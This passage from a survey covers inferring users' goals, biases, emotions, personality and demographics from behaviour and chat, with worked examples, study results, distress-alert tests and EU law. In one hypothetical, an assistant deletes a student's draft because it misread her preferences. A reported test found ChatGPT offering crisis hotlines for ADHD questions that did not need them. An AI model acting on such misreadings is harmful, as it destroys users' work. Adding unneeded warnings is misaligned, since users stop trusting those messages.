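The argument allows any planner, including ones unlike any human mind. One reply is to consider only psychologically plausible planners. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β already excludes a user who reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Computational rationality is stricter because it requires the planner to be the best one available to a mind with particular limits. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such theories could in principle suggest which planners are likely, but they doubt that anyone could work this out in practice for people's many biases. They especially doubt that it could be done by treating each bias as a good solution to problems our ancestors faced, since people don't want what evolution selected for.

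This reply doesn't refute the theorem, because choosing a family of planners is itself the kind of assumption the theorem shows is necessary. The useful question is whether that assumption is accurate enough.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build two known human failings into the planner: false beliefs and a tendency to abandon plans when temptation is near. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. When both sums are 30 days further away, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but changes her mind when the day comes. Unlike a naive planner, a sophisticated one foresees this change and avoids the temptation.

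In the researchers' example, someone makes three trips through a small town to eat, ending up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for random error infers that she prefers doughnuts. On the trip to the café, however, she took a longer route that avoided passing a doughnut shop, which someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have had no reason to do. The researchers' model accounts for preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error together, and gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

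Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54% inferred that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split. Because the walker was invented, the comparison is with human judgement rather than the truth, and the researchers call for a better standard.

The behaviour was still ambiguous in another test, in which participants saw only the roundabout trip to the café and learned that a noodle shop in the town was closed. Some explained the route by temptation, but others suggested that the traveller had wanted noodles and didn't know the shop had shut. The model also gave weight to several explanations, which is safer than choosing one when the evidence doesn't show which is right.

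The model makes a normative assumption when it defines the walker's true preference as the value of a meal before discounting and treats the pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias. Someone who thought enjoyment in the moment was what mattered would reverse these labels, and no record of the walker's routes could show that this was a mistake.

A bias that the observer knows about can even make a person easier to understand. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example in which someone near a dangerous hole could head for either of two rewards. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward she preferred, so her behaviour would not reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more. *Human irrationality* therefore attributes the observer's difficulty to not knowing the bias rather than to the bias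 itself.

### Learning the planner from tasks with known goals

A researcher who assumes the wrong bias can badly misread a person's behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she misjudged the time. An observer who assumed that she overvalues immediate pleasure might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and an assistant acting on this conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

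The researchers therefore tried to learn the planner from data. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One method also assumed that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, while another assumed instead that the person is close to rational.

The researchers tested the methods on 12 simulated walkers, some rational and others with biases or random errors, in grids with rewards in seven squares. A neural network served as the planner. The method with known goals was given 7,000 grids along with their rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The near-rational method began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. The researchers scored each method by the percentage of the maximum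 real reward that someone would collect by acting on the inferred rewards. They also measured how well each method predicted the walker's moves after the walls had changed. The last two columns are for a walker who gives in to temptation without foreseeing it.

| Method | Reward, average of all 12 | Reward, tempted walker | Moves predicted, tempted walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67% | 86% | 60% |
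| Assume Boltzmann choices | 80% | 74% | 59% |
| Learn the planner from known goals | 90% | 91% | 59% |
| Learn both, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 88% | 62% |
| Learn both, without that start | 3% | 3% | 71% |

The last row shows the theorem in practice. Without the assumption of near-rationality, the method was best at predicting what the walker would do but almost useless for inferring what the walker wanted. A company that chose between user models by how well they predicted clicks would have picked this method.

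Assuming that people are nearly rational doesn't exclude every degenerate split. In the indifferent split, every outcome scores the same, so nothing the user does can be a mistake. In the fully rational split, she is rewarded for doing whatever she does, so she makes no mistakes there either. Shah and colleagues' method further guards against such splits by starting from a perfect planner that responds to rewards, and by letting rewards depend only on which square the walker is in. The second restriction rules out a reward for doing whatever she does, because that reward depends on the action.

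The gains from learning were also less clear than they appear in the table. The neural network was an imperfect planner, which reduced accuracy. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner that assumed rationality, the new planner scored 96% for the tempted walker, higher than any learned planner. But it scored just 9% for a walker who made random errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, a system will need some knowledge of human biases as well as data.

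Mistaken beliefs about how a system works can also make sensible people look incompetent or perverse, as with the user who has confused the two icons. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that a user's actions are nearly optimal for the system she thinks she is using. They first use her behaviour in tasks with known goals to estimate what she believes each action will do, then use those beliefs to infer her goals in other tasks. Her mistake is about the controls, unlike that of Zhu and colleagues' simulated user, who misjudged the situation because of forgetting.

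Known goals matter here too. In principle the method could learn a user's beliefs and goals together, but Reddy and colleagues report that this usually made the beliefs too difficult to learn correctly. One known goal isn't enough, because if the data only show a user aiming for one target, everything she does fits the belief that every action leads straight to that target. Data on several targets rule this out, since she couldn't expect a single action to reach them all. The researchers also tried assuming that each action she takes is an attempt at some real action, so that she can only be mistaken about which control does what.

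In a study with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a spacecraft-landing video game, the estimated beliefs explained players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The system could then help a player without knowing her overall goal. It used her key press and her estimated beliefs to work out where she expected the craft to go next, then chose the action that would take it there. The method assumes her beliefs stay the same, which Reddy and colleagues consider reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the controls unintuitive. A beginner who was quickly learning the real physics would soon have the same problem as Harry, the warehouse worker in the previous section.

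### How far a wrong assumption misleads

All these methods assume a relation between what people want and how they behave, and that assumption is at best roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of error. Partial identifiability means that several rewards would produce the same behaviour even if the assumed relation were correct. Misspecification means that the assumed relation is wrong, and they argue that some misspecification will always remain outside very narrow settings.

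Partial identifiability is often harmless by itself. If people followed the Boltzmann rule, an observer who assumed it could correctly rank every possible way of behaving by how much they would like it. In the email example, an observer who assumes only that β is positive can tell that the user prefers to answer everyone, but not whether her preference is worth 12 seconds or ten minutes.

Misspecification is more serious. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how behaviour can differ from each standard model without making the inferred reward wrong, but their analysis gave no way to distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, introduced a measure of distance between rewards. Comparing the numbers directly would not work, because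 doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the preferences, while two sets of very small rewards can be numerically close and express opposite preferences. Their distance is zero when two rewards rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

In this analysis, a model is robust to a given kind of misspecification if the inferred reward is always within a chosen distance of the true one. The results suggest that the standard models are fragile, and that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

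For example, suppose that β is 1 and the user values Reply all just 0.1 minutes more than Reply. The Boltzmann rule predicts that she will choose Reply all 52.5% of the time, but Reply is slightly nearer to her cursor, which lowers the share to 47.5%. A program that ignores the distance infers that she values Reply 0.1 minutes more. An error of five percentage points in the model of her behaviour has reversed the inferred preference. If she had valued Reply all 2 minutes more, the same error would only have reduced the estimate to about 1.6 minutes.

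This definition of robustness covers every reward the person might have, so a model fails if it causes a large error for even one of them, though typical errors could be smaller. Skalse and Abate report that the experiments in *Human irrationality* confirmed that wrong models can cause large errors, but that the errors were smaller when the models were less wrong. This is a reason to improve a user model even if it can never be exact.

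A model can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this kind of error can sometimes be catastrophic for inferring rewards. The error is easy to make in software. For example, a user might never have noticed a program's one-click chart button and always make charts through a long series of menus. A model that assumes she considered the button will infer that she dislikes it.

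### Users who are learning or looking ahead

Most of these methods treat the planner as fixed, but a person using a new film service may not yet know what she likes. She might try comedies, documentaries and horror before settling on thrillers, and her early choices would be poor evidence of her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically what an observer could infer from such a person's choices, under two assumptions about how she learns.

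If we assume only that a user's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time, an observer can discover her favourite by predicting that she likes whatever she chose last. He will be wrong at first, but his total error stays within one unit of hers. He can't in general learn how much she likes the other options. For any method he uses, there is a user who fits the assumption but for whom the method's estimates of the full reward never become accurate. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers gives little sign of whether she would prefer a comedy or a documentary if the thrillers ran out.

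The other assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann rule while her estimates of her enjoyment gradually become correct. She then keeps choosing second-best films at a rate that depends on how much she likes them, so an observer who knows β can recover the full reward from how often she has chosen each kind. If he doesn't know β, the 73% problem remains even for a user who has finished learning.

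A similar difficulty arises when people look further ahead in some situations than in others. In their study of people on a simulated road and highway, Kim and colleagues could separate wants from behaviour only by assuming that a person has the same reward however far ahead she looks. In the road task, the inferred reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten combinations of road position and car distance they examined, but in six of them people more often stood still. On this account, people wanted to cross and waited because of what they could foresee.

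Prediction accuracy can't confirm that account, because a model that simply imitated people, with no reward or planning depth, predicted 69% of actions on the road and 79% on the highway, compared with 65% and 72% for Kim and colleagues' method. The depth estimates were also sometimes unstable. When the researchers trained the model repeatedly on the same highway data, the reproducibility of its estimates of how much each person's foresight changed near another car was only 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. As a better test, Kim and colleagues suggest changing people's foresight directly, for example by putting them under time pressure, and checking whether the estimate changes with it.

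### Fixing one unknown at a time

Researchers usually avoid the problem by fixing either the goal or the ability. They assign the goal when they want to measure ability. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues, for example, told people which menu item to find, so they could interpret search times as evidence about eyesight and memory. Researchers who want to infer a goal make an assumption about ability instead. In the first section's chart example, this was an assumption about how often people who want a chart open the Insert menu.

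The two steps can also be done one after the other, as in Reddy and colleagues' study. Suppose a designer gives the email user practice messages and tells her each time whom to answer. If a wrong choice adds one minute of work and she chooses correctly 73% of the time, her β is 1. If she then chooses Reply all 73% of the time with her own email, the designer can infer that she values it about one minute more than Reply. The designer could also tell from the practice messages if she had confused the icons, because she would usually press the wrong button.

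An assigned goal is useful only if the person adopts it. Participant S8 in the menu study may have cared more about avoiding mistakes than about speed, although everyone received the same instructions. Other participants might want to finish early or please the researcher.

Ability can also differ between the test and ordinary use. If the email user's β is 1 during practice but 0.5 on a busy afternoon, her 73% means that answering everyone is worth two minutes to her instead of one. Biases may also vary from task to task. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan the same way across tasks, but they call this a strong assumption because people often have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task.

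Assuming a user's ability causes the most serious errors for people whose abilities are unusual. Suppose a designer sets β at 5 because most users click accurately. For a user with a hand tremor whose β is really 0.1, a share of 73% would lead the program to infer a preference worth 12 seconds instead of ten minutes. If the program then moved Reply all into a submenu because she seemed to care little about it, she would use it even less, and the log would appear to confirm the program's estimate. A system can also ask her what she wants, though her answer may be mistaken too (see "Whether to defer to a user who may be mistaken").

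### When heavy use does not show what people want

Social media and video platforms often treat the time someone spends on a service as a sign of how much she values it, which assumes that people choose well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies what happens when this assumption is false. In its model, the platform wants to benefit its users but sees only their engagement, and the users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want overall.

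Suppose the first five video clips in a visit are each worth 2 units to a user, and each later clip leaves her 0.5 units worse off because she would rather be asleep. She can judge whether a visit is worth making before she opens the app, but once inside, she keeps watching for as long as the next clip tempts her.

| Design of the app | Clips watched per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
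| She has to choose each clip | 6 | 9.5 |
| The next clip starts by itself | 20 | 2.5 |
| Each clip also ends on a cliffhanger | 30 | −2.5 |

She watches more clips after each change, but the second design takes away most of the benefit, and under the third she would do better not to open the app at all. If she realises this, she stops using it, and her viewing drops from its highest level to nothing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, long sessions can bring users very little, and changes can steadily increase engagement until people suddenly quit.

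Higher engagement can leave the user better off. If the platform kept the original design and added five more clips worth 2 units each, she would watch 11 clips and the visit would be worth 19.5 units. In the model, the effect of more engagement depends on how the content changes, so the platform can't tell from viewing time alone whether a change has left users better or worse off. It would need other evidence, such as whether users turn automatic play off when the setting is easy to find, or what they say the next morning about the time they spent.

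## Estimating emotional states and traits

A company website rejects an employee's expense form for the third time. She frowns, types faster than usual and writes "wonderful" in the help window. A system with access to her camera and keyboard might draw conclusions about four things.

| | Meaning | The employee with the form | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | An outward sign that others can observe | She frowns and writes "wonderful" | A recording |
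| Feeling | What she feels at this moment | She is frustrated | Her own account at the time |
| Trait | How she tends to feel over months or years, compared with other people | She is calmer than most | A questionnaire, or observations on many different days |
| Capacity | What she can do about her feelings | She can calm down and finish the form | How she copes with setbacks of known difficulty |

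People often confuse emotional stability, one of the Big Five traits, with the capacity to regulate emotions. Two people may get upset equally often, but one may recover in a minute while the other stays upset all afternoon.

Capacity is the hardest of the four to estimate because different causes can produce the same behaviour, just as researchers can't separate preference from reliability using a log of button presses. If the employee returns to the form after two minutes, she may have been mildly annoyed and slow to recover, or very angry and good at calming herself. Or she may have chosen to stay angry because she was about to telephone the accounts department. To measure her capacity, a researcher would need to know how strong the provocation was and whether she was trying to stay calm, which ordinary computer records rarely show.

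Each kind of data has other possible causes that a system would have to rule out.

| Data | What it can bear on | What else could produce the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Typing rhythm | A change in feeling, compared with her normal rhythm on similar work | An unfamiliar keyboard, a difficult word, tiredness |
| Mouse movement | The same | A small button, a worn mouse, a hand tremor |
| Voice | Expression directly, and feeling indirectly | A noisy room, a cold, a bad connection |
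| Face | Expression directly, and feeling indirectly | Concentration, politeness, glare on the screen |
| Text | Feeling, if she describes it; traits, over a long period; capacity, if she describes how she coped | Sarcasm, jokes, fiction, questions asked for a friend |

### The case against reading emotions from faces

Technology companies have sold software that they claim can detect feelings from video of a face. The software relies on the assumption that people show each emotion with its own recognisable facial movements. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for this assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, concentrating on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

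1. Someone who sees a scowl and concludes that a person is angry needs P(angry | scowl). Watching angry people gives only P(scowl | angry). Barrett and colleagues call the step from the face to the emotion a reverse inference.
2. Four conditions have to hold before that step is justified. People must make the face often enough when they have the emotion (reliability) and seldom enough when they don't (specificity). Both patterns must hold across different groups of people and circumstances (generalisability). Other evidence must also confirm that the people really had the emotion (validity).
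3. Reliability is too low. People scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but an angry person may also smile, laugh or widen her eyes.
4. Specificity is too low. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating.
5. Generalisability is too low. People express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even within one situation.

They conclude that a scowl or a smile alone isn't enough to identify an emotion, though the six emotions occur with the expected facial movements more often than chance would predict.

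A better-than-chance link between an expression and an emotion may be of little use for inferring the emotion. Suppose an office worker is angry 5% of the time, and scowls 30% of the time when angry and 10% of the time otherwise. The probability that she is angry when she scowls is 0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 14%. Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70% to 90% for reliability and specificity as strong evidence for a link. If she scowled 80% of the time when angry and still only 10% of the time otherwise, the link would meet that standard, but she would be angry only about 30% of the times she scowled, because she is so seldom angry.

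### The reply from richer models and context

In a commentary published with the review, other emotion researchers argued that six emotions are too few and that testing six standard faces does not cover everything a face can reveal. They pointed to subtler responses, such as smiles of embarrassment and sympathetic sounds (Association for Psychological Science, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*). They recommended studying many more emotions and considering the face together with the voice, the body and the situation.

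*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* pursues part of this programme in an experiment with 45,231 videos of people's reactions, covering North America, Europe and Japan. It identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, and uses a neural network to relate them to 36 measures of facial movement. This is evidence that faces vary with feelings in more than six ways. But a pattern that is clear across thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to one person's face at a given moment. Barrett and colleagues also say that their conclusions apply to every emotion category that scientists have studied so far, so the two sides disagree about more than the number of categories.

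Researchers disagree less about context. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated the scenarios for 13 emotions, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. These movements were moderately reliable and specific only for fear, happiness and surprise. A separate group judged the photographs and inferred different emotions depending on whether they also read the scenario. The experiment shows how much observers rely on context, but not how often context leads them to the right answer, because the actors were portraying feelings rather than reporting them.

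Context can easily be better evidence of emotion than a facial expression. Suppose the office worker's program has just crashed and destroyed an hour's work, and that people in this position are angry half the time. Knowing about the crash raises the probability that she is angry from 5% to 50%. If she scowls at the same rates as before, seeing her scowl then raises it to 75%. A program that can detect its own crashes might do better to apologise and recover her file than to use a camera to read her expression.

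Adding signals helps only if they don't share the same error. A raised voice and a tense face both fit anger, but both could also come from a user trying to make herself heard on a bad line. A system that treated the two signals as independent would count that one cause as two pieces of evidence and wrongly become very confident that she was angry.

### Confusion and satisfaction in search logs

Search logs have a similar problem, because they record what people clicked but not how they felt about the results. In *Beyond the Click*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026) used language models to add this missing information to 50,000 sessions of web search, technical questions and film ratings. The models gave each action one of six labels from Information Foraging Theory, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. "Poor scent" means that the results don't match what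 the person needs, "leaving patch" means that they have given up on their current path, and "foraging success" means that they have found what they wanted. One model proposed labels, and a second challenged them and made the final decision.

Three doctoral students labelled 500 sessions to provide the ground truth. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The system matched their labels 92.4% of the time, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions on the same 500 sessions until it reached that figure. They also included a few of those sessions in the instructions as examples. Accuracy on new sessions could well be lower.

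More importantly, nobody asked the people who had searched. The students and the models interpreted the same records, so they could agree and both be wrong. A person who issues several searches, clicks nothing and stops would probably count as having given up. She might have found the answer in the text of the results page, or a colleague might have called her away, as in the example of the user at the Insert menu. Zerhoudi and Granitzer treat an answer on the results page as a success, but their web search data did not include those pages.

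They also tested whether the labels helped a program predict behaviour. On film ratings, adding the labels to behavioural data improved the F1 score by up to 6.6%. The F1 score combines the share of real cases a program finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The gain over randomly shuffled labels was only 1.8%, which suggests that much of the improvement did not depend on matching each action with the right label. On web search, where clicks already predicted behaviour well, the labels made almost no difference. To show that the system can detect confusion, researchers would need people to report, during a search, whether they were confused.

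### Predicting personality from ChatGPT histories

Researchers can at least check predictions of personality traits against an established questionnaire. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) of ETH Zurich collected 62,090 conversations from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model used for classifying text, to predict each person's Big Five traits. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reports that the participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and took a standard personality test. She reports accuracy of up to 61%, with the best results for agreeableness and emotional stability and the worst for conscientiousness.

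The model sorted people into three classes for each trait, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Geekweek's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować*, a Polish news report, gives the model's accuracy as 35.0% to 61.8%, depending on the data. The lowest figure is barely better than guessing, and even the highest is hard to judge without the sizes of the classes. If 55% of people fell into one class for a trait, a program that put everyone in that class would be right 55% of the time without using their messages.

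Cögendez and colleagues say that the model beat random guessing "in multiple cases", a more cautious claim than the headlines made. They give the example of extraversion, where accuracy on conversations about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline. This gain is relative, so a baseline of 33% would rise to 48%, and the model would still be wrong about more than half of the people. Since the researchers tested five traits on several kinds of conversation, the highest result is probably partly due to luck.

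Desmarais also reports that predictions improved with longer chat histories, as one would expect of a lasting trait. This is little evidence that the model can detect feelings, since it can correctly place someone in the most emotionally stable class without identifying whether she is upset today.

When a chatbot estimates a user's personality, the questions it asks can matter as much as the amount of text it reads. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) describes a study in which 600 Americans exchanged 15 messages each way with a chatbot built on ChatGPT, then completed a personality questionnaire. When the researchers told the chatbot to assess personality during the conversation, its estimates correlated with the questionnaire at 0.44 on average. When they told it only to get to know the user, the correlation was 0.22, and when it acted as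 an ordinary assistant, the estimates were much worse. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the estimates account for, about 20% in the first case and 5% in the second.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues' predictions from Amazon browsing had a correlation of only 0.10. Free conversation about one's own life isn't always enough for accurate predictions either. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three language models on 555 interviews in which people described recent emotional and social experiences. They concluded that the models had clear limitations and urged caution about using them in psychology or medicine.

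All these studies measure success against people's questionnaire answers about themselves. If someone thinks she is calm and writes to a chatbot as a calm person would, a prediction that she is calm could count as correct even if her family would dispute it.

### Detecting distress in chatbot conversations

A system that detects possible distress in a user may need to act within minutes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By September 2026 the company claimed more than 1 billion weekly users, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. If the shares had not changed, about 700,000 people a week would have shown the first kind of sign and about 1.5 million the second. These estimates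 are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, so they may include people who are writing fiction or worried about a friend, and will miss people who hide how they feel.

#### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 0.07% of users are in the rarer kind of emergency. A detector for it has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of these users, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For a million users, the results would be as follows:

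| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an emergency | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Not in an emergency | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,658 | 989,342 | 1,000,000 |

Only 665 of the 10,658 alarms, or about 6%, are correct. The detector is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of an emergency from 0.07% to 6%. But someone who treated every alarm as an emergency would be wrong about 15 times for each time she was right.

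Catching every real case, a sensitivity of 100%, would raise the share of correct alarms only to 6.5%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, since a specificity of 99.9% would raise the share to 40%. False alarms also make it difficult to measure how common emergencies are. This detector would flag 1.07% of users, so a company that counted alarms would overestimate the number of emergencies fifteenfold.

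A second check can also help. If another detector with the same accuracy examined everyone the first one had flagged, and its errors were independent, 86% of the people flagged twice would be in an emergency. The two checks together would miss about 10% of real cases, compared with 5% for the first alone. The errors would not be fully independent if both detectors read the same message, because a line from a short story could mislead them both. Evidence from several conversations is more independent, but waiting for it delays help for someone who mentions suicide for the first time.

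#### A test of alerts to parents

If a parent's account is linked to a teenager's, ChatGPT can alert the parent when OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious danger. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested these alerts after OpenAI launched its ChatGPT for Teens features in August 2026. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, linked each to a parent's account and played four teenagers in crisis. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The testers described the crisis explicitly in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of the accounts produced an alert.

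The organisation also ran standard sets of prompts over several weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The prompts led to two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, and 251 of these called for a crisis resource. They also led to two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the relevant topic.

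Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. Its results fit that explanation but don't establish it. When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it said that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer. Fowler (2026), writing for the organisation in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says testers saw failures "well beyond that window". Neither source gives the number of failures on each side of the three-hour mark. The accounts that did produce alerts had also covered many more topics and were on a paid plan, whereas the new ones were free. A cleaner test would link a set of identical accounts, wait a day, give half of them some history and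 then hold the same conversation on all of them.

If OpenAI does wait for evidence to accumulate, the base-rate arithmetic is a reason to do so, but mainly when each message is ambiguous. An explicit request for a suicide plan is much stronger evidence than a gloomy remark, and a well-calibrated detector would give it much more weight even on a new account.

ChatGPT may have recognised distress even when it didn't alert parents. Alerts were rare, but when testers sent prompts about suicide and self-harm that called for a crisis resource after the launch, 88% of its replies directed the teenager to some form of help and 77% named a hotline. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although psychiatrists had judged that none of them needed one.

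An unnecessary hotline number does a teenager little harm, though Common Sense Media notes that she may stop reading such messages if she sees them too often. An alert to a parent can do more harm, even when the detector is right. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, who might have received the alert. The test can't measure how often alerts are false, because all its long conversations were about crises. That would require many ordinary teenage conversations, including dark jokes, song lyrics and homework on *Romeo and Juliet*. Teenagers who register as adults don't trigger these alerts unless OpenAI's age prediction identifies them (see "When an estimate is certain enough to act on").

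Explicit statements about mental health are easier to interpret than indirect signs. Common Sense Media (2025), working with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. A teenager may reveal such a condition only through scattered remarks about sleep, food and friends.

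### The European ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble lists the main shortcomings of such systems as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three that Barrett and colleagues identified in research on faces. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may find it hard to refuse monitoring.

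The clause that sets out the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but elsewhere the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from such data. The European Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the definition in EU data protection law, this one doesn't require that the data could identify the person.

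Typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, so an employer may not use it to infer that the employee with the expense form is frustrated. The text she types is not biometric data, so the ban does not cover software that classifies a message such as "I have had enough of this form" as frustrated. On a telephone call, the ban likewise covers inferences from tone of voice, which is biometric, but not from a transcript.

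One argument for this distinction is that people can choose their words more easily than they can control their faces or the rhythm of their typing. But an employer who analysed a year of an employee's messages might learn more about her feelings than a camera would show. The ban would not apply to that analysis, although data protection law would. A separate rule in the Act covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities (see "Exploiting and changing the people who are modelled").

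The ban also depends on what the system is meant to infer. The Act's preamble does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. An employer may therefore be allowed to use software that infers tiredness from slow typing, but is not allowed to use software that infers sadness from it, even though the typing alone may not show which inference is right. A school could also scan pupils' messages to a chatbot for signs of distress without breaching the ban, but it generally could not use their webcams to look for sadness in their faces.

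## What language models infer about the person they talk to

A user asks a chatbot how to remove a wine stain from a bridesmaid's dress. Later in the conversation, she asks what salary to request in a new job, and the chatbot suggests less than it would have suggested to a man. One explanation is that her first message indicated her gender, the language model behind the chatbot represented her as a woman, and this representation lowered the salary it suggested. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

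| Claim | In the example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The text reveals the fact | A reader could guess from the first message that she is a woman | Guesses about real users that beat always naming the most common group |
| The model represents the fact | Something inside the model stands for "this user is a woman" | Reading the fact from inside the model more accurately than from the words alone |
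| The answers depend on the fact | The model suggests a lower salary because she is a woman | Changing only that fact, or the model's representation of it, and getting a different answer |

A model could fail to use a clue to a user's gender that any reader would notice. It could also represent the user as a woman and still give her the same advice about pay as it would give a man. And its advice could change without any estimate of gender, if mentions of weddings led it to suggest lower salaries to men and women alike.

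There is good evidence that some texts reveal such facts about their writers. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti et al., 2026) summarises earlier studies in which language models inferred characteristics of social media users from their posts better than chance, in one case nearly as well as people did. Inferring characteristics from student essays was harder, though the essays revealed a writer's command of English better than their gender. The predictions of personality from chat histories in the previous section are evidence of the same kind, and they don't show what a chatbot represents or uses while it is talking to someone.

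### The dashboard study

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, investigated whether Meta's openly released model Llama-2-Chat-13B represented a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They needed an open model to read its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. In this model, each layer produces 5,120 numbers for each word or piece of a word.

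The researchers also needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew. They couldn't find suitable ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write about 13,900. A typical instruction gave the user's gender and asked for a conversation that reflected it. GPT-4 then guessed the characteristic from each conversation, and its guesses matched the assigned label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could not reliably judge a user's education unless the user mentioned it.

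They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a fact from the activations. Each probe multiplies the 5,120 activations by weights, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

P(user belongs to the group) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)))

The x values are the activations, and the w values are weights that the probe learns from 80% of the conversations. Each group had its own probe. For example, one probe separated adolescents from all other users. To read a user's age, the researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and took the activations at its last word. They called the probes that used these activations reading probes. The control probes used the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model replied.

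On the remaining 20% of conversations, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time and the control probes 91% to 96%. Accuracy generally rose from the earlier layers to the later ones. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text.

### What the wording gives away

A probe could reach these scores even if the model had no estimate of its user. Activations carry information about the words in a conversation, and a language model told to write like a teenager will probably choose words that identify a teenager. To measure how much the words alone could explain, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained ordinary classifiers on the same conversations, using only counts of words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters. He calls their accuracy the floor. A probe must score above it to provide evidence that the model has computed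 anything beyond the wording.

| Attribute | Naming the most common group | Wording of whole conversation | Wording of user's messages | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 91% | 94% | 91% |
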